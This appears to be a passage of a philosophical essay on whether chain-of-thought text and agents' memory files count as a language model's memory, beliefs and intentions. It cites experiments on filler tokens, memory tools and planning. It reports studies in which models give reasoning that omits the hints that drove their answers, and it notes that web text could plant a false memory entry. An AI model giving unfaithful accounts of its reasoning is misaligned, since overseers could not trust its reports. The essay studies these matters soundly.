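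On He and colleagues' problem with 60 states, the accuracy ceiling without a written chain of states is 1 in 60, or 1.67%, if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. Small models that had learned to write the current state after every move got every answer right on lists of up to 128 moves. When the researchers replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to between 1.48% and 1.88%. Models also trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct final answers scored 71% to 80% with their chains and under 2% without them.

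These models clearly use the text they write to compute, but they had learned from examples that did the same. For this reason, He and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which write their reasoning in ordinary language. The prompt named 60 orientations of an object, stated how each rotation changed each one, and listed the rotations to apply. With its full chain, the largest model found the final orientation 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% of the time after eight. With filler or no chain, no model got above 3%.

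The Qwen3 models needed to write because they hadn't learned to solve the problem in one pass. Their failure without a chain isn't further evidence for the limit on depth, because four rotations are far below that limit. A model with 8 layers had tracked about 110 moves in one pass, and the Qwen3 models have many more layers. They also failed without a chain on two easier versions of the problem, which fixed-depth circuits can solve.

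Buckner's *The Talking of the Bot with Itself* describes another explanation of why writing helps, from Prystawski and colleagues. A model learns which things go together from texts that each cover only a small part of the world. If two facts never occur together in training, the model may be unable to get from one to the other directly, but an intermediate step can connect them. For example, many texts may mention the museum with 53rd Street, and many others 53rd Street with its stations, while few mention the museum and the stations together. Writing "53rd Street" gives the model the missing link, so it relies on the written text even in this very short computation.

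He and colleagues also altered the chains of four models on mathematics problems, where nobody knows the ceiling. Replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 percentage points on a set of 500 problems, and lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 points on the 2024 AIME, a competition for high school students. They then truncated Qwen3-32B's chains on the AIME problems.

| Share of the chain kept | Correct answers | Chains in which the kept part already stated an answer |
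|---|---|---|
| 25% | 13.3% | 15.8% |
| 50% | 33.3% | 38.3% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 68.3% |

The two right-hand columns rise together, which suggests that the final pass mostly copies an answer the chain has already stated. The effect of shuffling the sentences is consistent with this. Shuffling breaks the argument but leaves the sentence with the answer intact, and it changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points. Shuffling the individual tokens lowered accuracy as much as removing the chain did. He and colleagues think this is because putting the tokens back in order would take many steps, but the reason may just be that the models had never had to read such text.

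These experiments show that the finished chain stores the result, but they are much weaker evidence of how the model reached it. The order of the sentences may have been essential while the model was writing them, even if it made no difference afterwards. To find out whether an earlier step affected the result, we have to change that step and let the model continue from there.

### Dots in place of words

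If a chain of thought helped only by its length, its words wouldn't matter. In early work, Wei and colleagues tested this by having models produce a row of dots as long as the reasoning would have been. According to Gaskin, the number of tokens alone wasn't enough, and Lanham and colleagues later confirmed this.

But models can learn to use dots. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) trained Llama-type transformers on two artificial tasks. Buckner reports that the models could not solve the tasks without these filler tokens but reached 94% to 100% accuracy with them, and that the dots helped more as the inputs grew longer and more complex. To check that the model was computing something at the dots, Pfau and colleagues froze its weights, retrained only the last attention layer, and varied how many dots this layer could use. Accuracy rose with the number of dots.

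This is compatible with the limit on depth. A dot's content is fixed in advance, so it can't carry a result from the top layers back to the bottom. It only adds another column of vectors. That would help with a task that divides into independent parts, such as comparing the distances of forty stations from 53rd Street, but not with a long series of swaps, where each step needs the result of the one before.

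Pfau and colleagues' result shows that a model can compute something other than what its text shows. Ordinary words take up positions in the window just as dots do, and a model could use the vectors at those positions for something the words don't mention. If so, an observer could read every word of the chain and miss the computation that led to the answer. The words would then be a poor candidate for a mental state, even if the answer depended on having some text there.

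### Changing one step and following the consequences

We can use the envelopes for a simple test. The model has written 4, 4, 5. We change the 5 to a 3, rebuild the cache and let the model continue with the last two swaps, which are 5 with 1 and 3 with 2. With the address now at position 3, the first swap doesn't move it and the second moves it to position 2. The model will therefore answer "2" if it uses what it wrote, but will still answer "1" if it worked out the answer without using the written positions.

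It matters that the answer changes to the one the edited sentence implies. He and colleagues stress that their theorems don't require a chain to be readable or truthful. A model could in principle use "lamp" to mean position 5, or record its progress in its choice of punctuation, and the chain would still carry the computation, but not through its English meaning. To rule this out, we can also replace "position 5" with "the last position", which means the same thing here. The table shows what to expect from each kind of text.

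| Change to the chain | Text that carries the computation by its meaning | Text that reports a finished computation | Text that helps only by its length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace it all with dots | Answer usually wrong | Answer unchanged | Answer unchanged, if the model can use dots |
| Change one step and continue | New answer follows from the changed step | Answer unchanged | Answer unchanged |
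| Reword one step and continue | Answer unchanged | Answer unchanged | Answer unchanged |

An unchanged answer in the second row may mean that the model ignored the changed step, or that it detected the error and corrected it. If it writes "wait, that should be position 5", it has read the step and rejected it, much as Otto might reject an entry he thinks he copied wrongly. The model evidently has another way to work out the position, but it may still rely on its written steps when it detects no error in them.

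Editing also puts words into the chain that the model would probably never have written. Resampling avoids this. We cut the chain just before the sentence in question and let the model continue from there, say, a hundred times. In some continuations it will write that the museum is on 53rd Street, and in others it may give a different street or none. We can then compare the stations it recommends in each case. The weights and everything before the cut are the same every time, so apart from rounding and the random choice of the answer's own tokens, any difference in the answers must come through the newly written text. Later sentences may cause some of that difference, though. Smolin and Wilder's comparison of separate pieces of reasoning gives the same kind of evidence, but for whole pieces rather than single sentences.

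Editing is the more useful test for the museum example, because a model that knows the address may write "53rd Street" in all hundred continuations. If we change the street to 51st and the model still recommends the same station without comment, the sentence was probably a report that the model didn't use to choose the station.

### What unfaithful reasoning shows

Models often give reasons other than the ones that led to their answers. In work that Gaskin describes, Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that a model told to choose answer A would argue fluently for A without mentioning the instruction. Chen and colleagues (2025) studied newer models that write out long reasoning before they answer, and found cases where the models used a hint without mentioning it. If a model switches to the hinted answer when the hint is added, the hint made the difference, and anyone can check whether the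 written reasoning mentions it.

Suppose a user adds, "I think it's the station on the corner." The model writes about 53rd Street and distances, then recommends the station on the corner, which it wouldn't have done without the remark. The written reasoning is an incomplete record of what influenced the answer because it omits the remark. The sentence about 53rd Street may or may not have affected the answer too. It may have narrowed the choice to two stations before the user's remark decided between them, or the model may have selected the station first and added the street to make the recommendation look well founded.

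If a model's written reasoning omits something that influenced its answer, the omission does little to show that what the model did write isn't memory. Otto's notebook doesn't record why he likes modern art, or that he is going to the museum partly because a friend praised it. The notebook therefore gives an incomplete account of his reasons, but Clark and Chalmers's argument concerns only the museum's address, which he wrote down and uses.

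A made-up step is more damaging, because it suggests that the sentence had no effect on the choice it was supposed to explain. The sentence may still affect what the model does next. Suppose the model writes "I compared the walking distances, and this station is closest" without having compared anything. The sentence is a false account of what the model did. But if the model then plans the rest of the day around that station, and would have planned it differently had the sentence named another one, the sentence is working as a stored premise. Whether a report is faithful depends on what happened before the model wrote it, so an unfaithful report can still work as memory for later steps.

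People misreport their reasons too. Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, describe someone who has a good health reason to eat vegetables but may really eat them to placate her parents. If that were her motive and she told us she ate them for her health, she would be wrong, but we wouldn't conclude that she had no beliefs about vegetables or couldn't think.

The fact that people misreport their reasons is a good answer to someone who thinks unfaithful models can't have beliefs, but it doesn't answer someone who doubts that those beliefs are in the chain of thought. The woman's beliefs are separate from what she says about them, so she can still have them even if her report is false. In the model's case, the written sentence is itself the proposed belief. If that sentence had no effect, it wasn't the belief, though the model may still have a belief about the station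 somewhere in its vectors or weights.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, considers chains of thought as a possible record of a system's attitudes, such as its beliefs and goals. He proposes "thought logging", which involves building a second system to list the first one's attitudes over time. In his chess example, the log might list the goal of winning, a judgement with 80% confidence that a certain queen move will win, the goal of making that move, and the move itself. A complete log may be impossible because anyone who believes one thing arguably also believes endless trivial consequences of it, so he suggests recording only active or important attitudes. An ideal log would also show which attitudes led to which others.

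A chain of thought already consists of sentences, some of which state goals and probabilities, so Chalmers thinks it could at best serve as a sort of thought log. But he objects that chains are often unfaithful and probably leave out important attitudes. They are also of little use for systems that don't normally reason in writing, because a chain produced only for the observer plays no part in what such a system does. These are strong objections to using chains as logs, but the first two have less force against counting particular sentences as working memory, since nobody expects a person's working memory to accurately list everything else in her mind. The last objection applies to both uses, because a sentence that plays no part in what the system does can't be its memory.

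### Whether a belief needs a change in the weights

Chalmers also says that a neural network's currently active attitudes would be encoded in its activations (the vectors it computes as it runs), while attitudes it holds without using them would be in its weights. This leaves no obvious place for text, which is surprising because Chalmers was one of the philosophers who argued that Otto's belief was in his notebook.

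Gottlieb and colleagues use the same idea to argue that what a user types can't be a reason on which a language model acts. They distinguish a reason that merely counts in favour of doing something from a motivating reason, which guides what someone does. On the main philosophical accounts, they argue, a person must believe something for it to be her motivating reason. A language model's standing beliefs, if it has any, are plausibly in its weights, and chatting doesn't change the weights, so what a user types can't become one of the model's beliefs. The same would presumably hold for what the model writes to itself.

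This argument is persuasive about the bare model, and it fits the earlier point that a model serving two users doesn't remember the address that either of them gave. But Gottlieb and colleagues say that they will often speak of the underlying model rather than its instances, and they hope nothing depends on this choice, when it matters a great deal to this argument. The state of a virtual instance or a language agent changes with every sentence it takes in, although the weights stay the same. If such a thing can have beliefs at all, we can't assume that they are all in the weights.

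When Otto writes down the address, his brain may store nothing lasting about 53rd Street. If a new belief had to be in the same place as his old ones, he could never acquire one by writing it down, and Clark and Chalmers would be wrong. They may be, but the argument about weights assumes this without proving it. It also leaves out currently active judgements, which Chalmers locates in the activations and which do change during a chat. When Inga notices a street sign, she can turn left because of it before she has stored anything.

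### The comparison with inner speech

People also reason in words, often silently, and most of us regard this as part of thinking. Buckner starts his account of inner speech with a dispute about young children's habit of talking to themselves when nobody is listening. The psychologist Jean Piaget thought this was a by-product of not yet having learned to talk with others, and that it didn't develop into anything else. Lev Vygotsky thought it helped children direct their attention and solve problems, and that it later became the silent inner speech of adults. The two disagreed about whether the words contribute to thinking, as people now do about chains of thought.

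Psychologists have tested this in ways that resemble the experiments on models. Gaskin cites a 1978 study in which children talked to themselves more when the task was harder, which Piaget's view doesn't predict. In another study he cites, from 2018, repeating an irrelevant letter while watching a sequence of hand movements made participants worse at copying it, but tapping in a spatial pattern did not. Repeating a letter is rather like replacing a model's chain of thought with filler, because it occupies the channel for words without saying anything useful. Buckner suggests, with Pfau's dots in mind, that the "ums" and pauses in human speech may give people extra time to compute.

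People depend less on words than language models do. Some people report an almost constant inner monologue and others almost none. In a study that Buckner describes, people with less inner speech did worse at judging rhymes and remembering words, but not noticeably worse at switching between tasks. People can often use mental images instead, or count on their fingers. An ordinary transformer has no such alternative when a task needs more steps in a row than one pass allows, so it must write something down. Some experimental models pass vectors from step to step instead of words, but He and colleagues show that these models also need more steps for longer problems.

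This makes written reasoning more indispensable to the model than inner speech is to a person, but something can be indispensable without being part of a mind, as reading glasses are for some people. The comparison supports a more limited claim. If silent words can be part of Inga's thinking because they help her work out the route, then we shouldn't reject a chain of thought as part of the model's thinking just because it consists of words or, by the parity principle, just because those words are outside the network.

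However, philosophers disagree about whether inner speech is itself thought. Buckner reviews the view that reasoning happens mainly in words, but he prefers the view that words are one medium among several and also help coordinate the rest of the mind. He doesn't think a language model alone could be the thinker, since it lacks long-term goals and lasting memories of its own past. He proposes using language models to supply the inner speech of a larger system that also has memory, perception and control of its actions. In such a system, the sentence about 53rd Street would belong to the whole agent, just as a sentence Inga says silently to herself belongs to her and not to her language faculty.

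## Judging an agent's memory files

A line in a memory file has no effect until something loads it into a context window. The tests for text in the window then apply, but things can go wrong earlier. The agent may never save the museum's address, may save it but never look it up, or may look it up after the museum has moved. The model also shares the work of saving and retrieving text with a harness, a developer and sometimes other people, and it isn't obvious how much of that work the agent must do itself for the file to count as its memory.

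### From saving an entry to correcting it

Anthropic's *Memory tool*, the documentation for a feature of the Claude models, describes one such system as of November 2026. The model has six commands to view, create, edit, add to, delete and rename files in a memory directory. It writes a request, and the developer's application carries it out on storage the developer chooses and returns the result as text in the context window.

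Suppose a user planning a trip mentions a museum's address, and Claude saves it in a file called "trip". A week later, a new conversation starts with an empty context window. Anthropic's interface adds an instruction to check the memory directory before doing anything else and to assume that the context could be lost at any moment. Claude requests a listing, which shows the files' names and sizes but not their contents, and has to decide from the names which to open. If the user asks only about plans for Thursday, Claude might not open "trip".

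To correct an address in a memory file, Claude supplies the old words and the new ones. In Anthropic's recommended implementation, the edit fails if the old words appear twice in the file. The command changes one file at a time, so a copy of the address in another file stays wrong until Claude edits that too. An entry can also disappear without Claude deleting it, because Anthropic advises developers to delete files that have gone unread for a long time.

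In other systems, the harness does more. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of memory file in Claude Code, an agent for programmers. People write CLAUDE.md files to give standing instructions, and Claude writes notes for itself, deciding what is worth keeping. The harness automatically loads the main files of both kinds at the start of every session. It loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kB of Claude's notes, so an address on line 300 of them would not be in the window at that point.

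The residents of Smallville, the simulated town from 2023, had even less control. According to Khan and Lipizzi, the program selected which memories to retrieve for them by recency, importance and relevance.

Memory files seem to help. In 2025, Anthropic reported that clearing old material from the context window improved an agent's performance on an internal set of search tasks by 29%, and that also adding memory files raised the improvement to 39%. But we can't tell from an average over many tasks whether an agent relied on a particular entry.

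### Summaries that the agent did not write

In compaction, a harness replaces the earlier conversation with a summary. That summary and any files are then the agent's only record of what came before, though the agent may have had no part in writing the summary.

*The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* (Waites, 2026) describes a system in which a second process monitors how full the context window is. At a set threshold, this process performs a compaction, in which it pauses the agent, has another language model summarize the window's contents, replaces them with the summary and resumes the agent. To test the system, Waites set the threshold to zero, so that a single message triggered a compaction, and then asked the agent whether it had experienced one. The agent said no. It described the summary accurately but said the system had provided it as a briefing at the start of the conversation. After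 Waites added the number of compactions so far to the context, the agent answered correctly.

The information is still memory even though the agent was wrong about where it came from. Inga may be sure she read the museum's address in a newspaper when a friend actually told her, but she still believes the address. The more serious problem is that the agent had no reason to treat the summary with caution. Waites points out that every compaction loses something, and after several rounds an agent can lose track of what the user said at the beginning. If the user corrected the address early on and the summary kept only the original, the agent would probably accept the wrong address as readily as Otto accepts what his notebook contains.

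One remedy is to "pin" a passage, such as an address the user gave, so that the harness copies it word for word into each new version of the context. Without pinning, anyone judging the agent needs the original conversation as well as the summary, because the model that wrote the summary chose its wording.

### Whether the agent has to open the notebook itself

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) describe "Digital Andy", which combines a GPT-3.5 model with a searchable store of 58 of Andy Clark's publications, almost a million words. They divided the texts into passages and converted each passage into a vector that reflects its meaning. When a user asks a question, an application converts it the same way, finds the passages with the closest vectors and puts them in the prompt. The model then answers in Clark's style. This technique is called retrieval-augmented generation.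 The question is whether it gives the model an extended memory, as the notebook does for Otto.

Smart and colleagues first consider what they call the redundancy problem, which is that the model may already have learned in training what the store contains. Without the store, it answered an ordinary prompt of "Who is Otto?" with remarks about the German origins of the name, but correctly identified Otto when told to impersonate Clark. It had evidently learned about him in training, whereas Otto has no other memory of the museum's address. Smart and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter as long as the model uses what it retrieves. If Inga knows the address but habitually checks a notebook, the notebook guides her as it guides Otto. Similarly, someone who could do a long multiplication in her head may still do it on paper, and if the paper is part of her thinking at all, her ability to do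 without it doesn't change that. Redundancy would be a problem only if the model didn't use the passages it retrieved. They think it does use them, partly because its answers were better with the store. Asked about the "Dark Room Problem", for example, it missed the connection with Clark's work on prediction until it had the relevant passages.

They answer no because of the agency problem. Otto opens his notebook because he wants to see the exhibition, but Digital Andy's model doesn't start the search or choose the passages. The application receives the question, searches the store, calls the model and passes on the answer, so one could just as well say that the model extends the application. They imagine that Otto has an assistant, George, who looks things up for him. If George acts on Otto's requests or anticipates his needs, he might be part of the network that supports Otto's beliefs.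 But the application doesn't work for the model in either way. According to a footnote, this is the view of Smart, the lead author, and the authors disagree about how much the problem matters.

The disagreement is understandable, because the answer depends on what "Digital Andy" refers to. Smart and colleagues first use the name for the model together with the retrieved information, but when they discuss agency they equate Digital Andy with the model. If the name instead refers to the whole language agent, the application is part of its harness and the search begins inside the agent. The files are then also inside the agent by definition, but that doesn't make their entries beliefs.

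Remembering also probably doesn't have to begin with a decision. When someone asks Inga where the museum is, the address may come to mind without her choosing to search for it, yet the process that found it is part of her. A better requirement would be that the process that selects the entry belongs to the same bearer that uses the entry.

Smart and colleagues suggest that newer models, which decide for themselves when to search, may escape the agency problem. Claude with its memory tool is a good test case. The application still carries out every request, but only as George would if Otto asked him to fetch something. The automatic instruction to look at the directory first is more worrying because it comes from Anthropic. But Otto might check his notebook each morning because a doctor told him to, and Claude still has to decide which file suits the task. When Claude opens "trip" because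 the user has asked about the museum, its position is close enough to Otto's to escape the problem.

Claude Code's automatically loaded notes don't pass this test if the bearer is the virtual instance, because the harness puts them in the window before the instance produces anything. This is awkward because automatic loading also makes the notes more reliably available than a file the model might fail to open, so constant use and agency can conflict.

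### How fast a lookup has to be

Khan and Lipizzi, who read the first two notebook conditions as a demand for speed, turn this demand into a formula. Suppose one step of reasoning takes r seconds, one lookup takes c seconds, and the agent makes f lookups per step. If memory may take up at most a share β of the total time, then fc ≤ β(r + fc), and the largest number of lookups the agent can afford per step is

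f_max = (β / (1 − β)) × (r / c).

If each reasoning step takes one second and a tenth of that time is reserved for memory, an agent can make about 950 lookups per step in a store inside its own program. With a store in the cloud, the limit is about 0.36 if the agent also has to convert each query into a vector over the network, so even one lookup would exceed the reserved time.

To see whether this affects what agents do, Khan and Lipizzi gave two small GPT-5 models 24 security alerts to sort over four turns. Half were reworded duplicates of earlier alerts, and the models could see only the last four exchanges. Before each investigation, the harness checked a store for an earlier investigation of the same alert. It could spend at most 100 milliseconds per turn on these checks and skipped any that didn't fit. The researchers then slowed the store down. The table gives averages over five sets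 of alerts, with a range where the two models differed.

| Delay added to each lookup | Lookups made per run | Investigations repeated, out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19 | 0.0 |
| 5 ms | 19 | 0.0 |
| 15 ms | 17 | 1.4–1.6 |
| 30 ms | 8–9 | 4.0–4.4 |
| 50 ms | 4 | 6.2 |
| 110 ms | 0 | 7.2 |

The store never gave a wrong answer, so the delay caused harm only by preventing checks. The last row follows from the design, since a 110-millisecond lookup can't finish within a 100-millisecond limit. When the researchers raised the limit to 500 milliseconds at the same delay, the smaller model repeated only 1.6 investigations. When they loaded the store's contents once at the start of each turn, with no checks in between, the models repeated only 0.4 to 0.6. The experiment shows that slow memory can make an agent act as if it had forgotten something, but it doesn't establish how fast a tool must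 be to count as part of a mind.

The formula also excludes Otto's notebook, because finding a page takes longer than a thought. Khan and Lipizzi accept this and class the notebook as long-term memory rather than working memory. That seems right, so the limit on delay matters little for the museum file. An agent that opens the file once in the morning can have a standing belief about the address even if opening it takes a full second.

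A fast store didn't ensure that agents used it, either. In the experiment whose agents read a fast store only once per run, a user stated five requirements for a trip, then asked the agent to list them after they had left its context window. The agents couldn't see what they had already saved, so they saved some requirements up to four times in different words. Their single search returned at most eight notes, many of them duplicates. The four models recalled 3.6 to 4.8 of the five requirements on average, and the store contained every requirement they missed. In a later repetition, the smallest model sometimes saved facts but never searched the store.

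In the experiment with the alerts, the harness checked the store before every investigation, and when the store was fast, the agents repeated no work. This store best met the condition of constant use, though the models never chose to open it. When a model has to open the file containing the museum's address on its own, we need logs of the occasions when the address mattered to count how often the model opened the file.

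### Answering without reading the file

How an agent organizes its files can matter more than how fast it can read them. *The Library Theorem* treats a store as N pages, each small enough to fit in the context window. Without an index, an agent looking for one item must read all N pages in the worst case, and (N + 1)/2 on average. With an index in which each page points to b others, it needs to read at most ⌈log_b N⌉ + 1 pages, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 500 pages and b = 10, the agent reads at most 4 pages with the index, compared with an average of about 250 without it. If the agent adds a page and searches again at each of T steps, the total number of pages it reads grows roughly as T² without an index and as T log T with one.

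The theorem applies a standard result about databases to language agents, and the paper's experiments largely confirm it. GPT-4o-mini had to find random strings among 500 items on 50 pages. It typically read 21 pages without an index and one page with an index. When the index pointed to the wrong pages, its accuracy fell from 94% to 58%, which is good evidence that it was following the index.

The agent made no mistakes when a two-level index covered a list of integers, but it got only 27% of the answers right when the same kind of index covered 200 encyclopedia entries on real topics. In most of the 30 trials with encyclopedia entries, it never opened a page of entries, and in 22 it used up its allowance of 100,000 tokens. According to the paper, the model recognized the topics and generated answers from its weights.

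Familiar content can't fully explain the failure, though, because the agent got every 200-entry trial right when the same entries had a simpler, one-level index. The extra step may have given it more opportunity to stop following the procedure. This failure may not carry over to current models. The stronger GPT-5.4 made no errors with random strings, but the paper doesn't report how it did with encyclopedia entries.

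Still, the model in the experiment had a store and ignored it, which Smart and colleagues said would be a problem. *The Library Theorem* also concludes that a model that bypasses its files in this way is not an extended cognitive system. The museum's real address is just as familiar, so to test a file we again need the false address, 51st Street, and a log showing whether the agent opened the file.

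### Measuring how much an agent needs its file

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) proposes a formal test of whether an agent has moved some of its memory into its surroundings. It defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees the agent made some other observation earlier. A folded page corner is an artifact for a reader who folds pages to mark her place, because it guarantees she saw the page unfolded before.

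Suppose an agent with capacity C reaches performance P in an environment with artifacts, and a second environment is identical except that its observations no longer guarantee anything about the past. The agent externalizes memory if every agent of the same design, with capacity C or less, performs worse than P in the second environment. If an agent needs a larger capacity C′ to match P there, then C′ − C is an upper limit on the amount of memory externalized.

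The experiments used simple learning programs, not language models, that had to find a goal on a 13-by-13 grid. Capacity was the number of adjustable weights. With the shortest path drawn on the floor, a program with 16 weights per action earned more reward than one with 64 weights per action and no path. By the study's measure, the path replaced at most 48 weights per action. In another version, the program's own movements left a slowly fading trail, which also reduced the capacity it needed in at least one comparison.

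We could measure a language agent's capacity by the length of its context window. If an agent with a memory file and an 8,000-token window plans trips as well as an agent with no file and a 30,000-token window, the file has replaced up to 22,000 tokens of context. This would be a useful measure of how much the agent depends on its file. If removing a file made no difference to the agent's performance, the file would be a poor candidate for memory.

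Needing a resource doesn't make it part of the agent. The programs on the grid also did better with landmarks that the experimenters had put there, which recorded nothing about the programs' past. By the same standard, a visitor who needs street signs to find a museum would have externalized memory to whoever put up the signs. The embedded view predicts this need just as well as the extended view does. Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that helping a cognitive process is different from being part of it, and their objection applies here. Martin and colleagues also argue that the paths meet criteria philosophers have proposed for external memory, such as being useful for decisions and open to change. The fixed paths are not open to change, however, and the researchers respond by suggesting that the criteria may need refining.

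### Entries that go out of date

Beliefs affect one another even when nobody is using them. In *Patrolling the mind's boundaries*, Weiskopf uses this to object to the argument from Otto's notebook. If we learn that a married couple has separated, we usually stop assuming that they share an address. He argues that a state doesn't play the role of a belief if it doesn't respond to other changes in this way.

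His main example is Waldo, whose memory is unreliable but better than Otto's. Waldo writes in a notebook that the museum is on 53rd Street. He later hears that the museum has been torn down, and he remembers this without writing it down. If he also remembered that the museum café makes a good latte, he would stop believing it, but the sentence in his notebook stays the same. Otto is worse off, because he might have the address on page 10 and the demolition on page 20. If both entries were beliefs, Otto would believe that the museum is on 53rd Street and that it no longer exists, and it is hard to predict what someone with those beliefs would do.

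Weiskopf doesn't require the updating to be unconscious or to work as it does in a brain. If Waldo checked every page whenever he learned something new, his notebook might qualify. But Weiskopf argues that hardly anyone does this, and that the larger and more useful a notebook becomes, the more likely it is to contain contradictions.

A language agent could be the diligent notebook keeper that Weiskopf thinks is rare. It can read a short file in one request and rewrite it in another, and Anthropic suggests that developers tell agents with cluttered files to keep the contents current. But giving an agent that instruction doesn't show that it follows it. For Claude Code, Anthropic warns that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions, and it asks users to check their instruction files for outdated instructions. At least for those files, users are responsible for some of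 the work that Weiskopf expects of the believer.

Khan and Lipizzi's trip experiment provides relevant measurements, although of duplicate notes rather than contradictory ones. When the agents learned or recalled something, they added a note and left the old ones unchanged, because their tools could save and search notes but not edit them. Khan and Lipizzi then added a filter that compared each new note with the most similar one in the store and discarded the new note if the similarity was 0.70 or more. The average number of requirements recalled rose to between 4.8 and 5.0, and the filter never blocked a new requirement.

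However, the user's requirements stayed the same throughout. Suppose the user had said "the museum is on 53rd Street" and later corrected this to 51st. The two notes would differ by a single word, so the filter might well discard the correction as a duplicate. The filter also returned "saved" whether or not it had saved anything, so nothing would prompt the model to try again. A feature that improves an agent's recall could therefore make its notes go stale in the way Weiskopf describes.

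His requirement that information be updated where it is stored is also a problem for people who think that language models have beliefs but that their files are only tools. When a user tells a model that the museum has closed, the weights don't change, so by this requirement nothing the model learned in training is a belief either. One could reply that it is enough for the model to take the closure into account when it answers, but then that should also be enough for a file. If the window contains both the museum's address and a note that the museum has closed, a capable model will probably tell the user not to go.

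This works only if both notes are in the context window at the same time. They will be if the harness loads a short file in full, but they may not be if a search returns only the eight closest notes or the model opens one file out of five. A fair test would have an agent save the museum's address, a plan for lunch at its café and the station to get off at. In a second conversation, we would tell the agent that the museum has moved. In a third, we would ask it to plan the day, and then we would check whether the station and the lunch have changed along with the address. If only the address has changed, the agent can correct an entry, but its file is not integrated in Weiskopf's sense.

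### Whose entry it is

Text in a context window can be one of the model's beliefs no matter who wrote it, and there seems to be no reason to be stricter about memory files. But a file outlasts the context window, so it also matters who maintains it. Here, an agent owns an entry if it can change the entry when it gets better information and the change is still there the next time it reads the file.

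Suppose first that the agent wrote "the museum is on 53rd Street" after a user mentioned it. If the agent opens the file when the address matters, relies on the entry, and corrects it after learning that the museum has moved, the case for counting the entry as part of its memory is about as good as the case for Otto's notebook. The memory would belong to the language agent, which still exists after the virtual instance that wrote the line is gone.

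Now suppose the developer put the museum's address in a file of standing instructions. The agent may rely on it even more, since the harness loads it every time. But if the museum moves, the agent may not be able to correct the address as it could in its own notes. Without permission to edit the file, it can use the new address for the rest of the conversation, but the next conversation will start with the old one. In Claude Code, an organization can install instructions that individual users can't switch off. An address in a file the agent can't edit still guides it, but is more like a sign on an office wall than something the agent remembers. Most of this difference disappears if the developer lets the agent correct the file.

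Reading the developer's file does not always show what information the agent has. According to Anthropic, people can leave comments for one another in a CLAUDE.md file, and the harness removes them before it loads the text. An address in such a comment won't be in the context window unless Claude opens the file with its reading tool.

A stranger could get an entry into an agent's memory file in two ways. Text on a web page might lead the agent to save "the museum is on 51st Street", or someone with access to the storage might change the line directly. Otto could notice unfamiliar handwriting in his notebook, but stored text has no handwriting, and one short sentence gives the model little style to recognize. The agent will probably treat the stranger's entry like its own.

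Although the line the stranger wrote can then be the agent's belief, we can't learn from it how the agent reasons. If the agent sends a visitor to 51st Street, the line explains the mistake, but the agent didn't choose that address by weighing evidence. The entry would read the same if the agent had misread a map and saved the wrong street itself. A record of who changed the file, and when, would let us tell the two cases apart.

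## Judging written plans as intentions

A file can contain a goal that nobody is pursuing. An agent's notes might include "visit the museum on Tuesday" because the agent once listed five ideas for the week and never chose among them. If the agent can find the line and accepts it as a record of what it wrote, the line meets most of the criteria for a belief. But an intention requires commitment, and the agent may not be committed to the visit.

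### What an intention does

A person can want to play basketball today and also want to finish a paper today, while knowing that she has time for only one. There is nothing irrational about that, but it would be irrational to intend to do both. The philosopher Michael Bratman (1984), in *Two Faces of Intention*, uses this example to distinguish intentions from desires. He sees intentions as parts of plans, which people use to coordinate what they do over time and with one another. On his account, an intention has four roles, and we can look for each of them in an agent:

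- It settles a question. Someone who finds two options equally attractive can pick one and plan around it. An agent's later reasoning should likewise start from the choice and not compare the options again.
- It resists reconsideration, because weighing everything again at every moment would take too long. A slightly better offer shouldn't make an agent reopen the choice, though serious news should.
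- It rules out conflicting options. An agent should turn down or question a request that clashes with its plan, even if the request doesn't mention the plan.
- It prompts reasoning about means. Someone who has decided to read a book today has to work out whether to borrow it or buy it. An agent should fill in the missing steps of its plan in time to carry them out.

In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) built these roles into a design for an artificial agent. One component proposes means, a filter discards options that conflict with the agent's plans, and a third component weighs the remaining options. The agent can still consider a conflicting option that meets preset conditions. If those conditions are too easy to meet, the plans no longer save the agent any deliberation. If the conditions are too strict, the agent misses important changes.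 An agent therefore fails the test of stability if it never gives up a plan or if it gives up every plan.

The design also separates the plans an agent has adopted from its library of recipes, which are beliefs about how to achieve things. A task list could contain either. Bratman points out that "plan" can mean an abstract structure or the state of mind of having that plan. A line in a file is a plan in the abstract sense, even if no one has adopted it.

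Pursuing two incompatible options doesn't always mean having conflicting intentions. Bratman describes someone playing two video games at once who knows that the machines are linked and that he can't hit both targets. He can sensibly try for each target without intending to hit both. Similarly, an agent that makes provisional bookings at two museums for the same hour may not have decided which one to visit. Its intentions conflict only if it treats both visits as settled.

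### A plan that appears nowhere in the text

Claude 3.5 Haiku's rhyming couplet about the carrot and the rabbit is the best-known case of a plan that a model hasn't written down. Anthropic's researchers tested whether the representation of "rabbit" at the line break had any effect by changing that representation. When they suppressed it, the model chose different words in the middle of the line, which led to "habit" instead. The same kind of intervention had no effect at other positions.

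The researchers also injected a representation of "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word 70% of the time. One poem began with a line about moonlight, which the model originally followed with "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", so the intervention changed the whole line and not just its last word. The researchers found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, though their method may have missed some.

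*What's the plan?* (2026) reports similar planning in 23 much smaller models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 1,050 lines of verse and 500 questions. To answer a question with "elephant", for example, a model has to write "an" first. The models already represented the answer at the end of the question, and changing that representation also affected the words leading up to the answer.

*Where is the Mind?* treats the "rabbit" representation as similar to an intention because it forms before the action, directs the action and causes the outcome it represents. It also plays one of the roles Bratman gives intentions, since the model chooses the earlier words as means to the ending. But "habit" was active at the line break as well, so the model may not have settled on either word. The two representations may be more like competing desires than intentions, which shouldn't conflict in this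 way. The interventions show that the "rabbit" representation controls the line, but they didn't test whether it resists reconsideration, for example whether the model would keep to its choice if a user suggested a slightly better rhyme.

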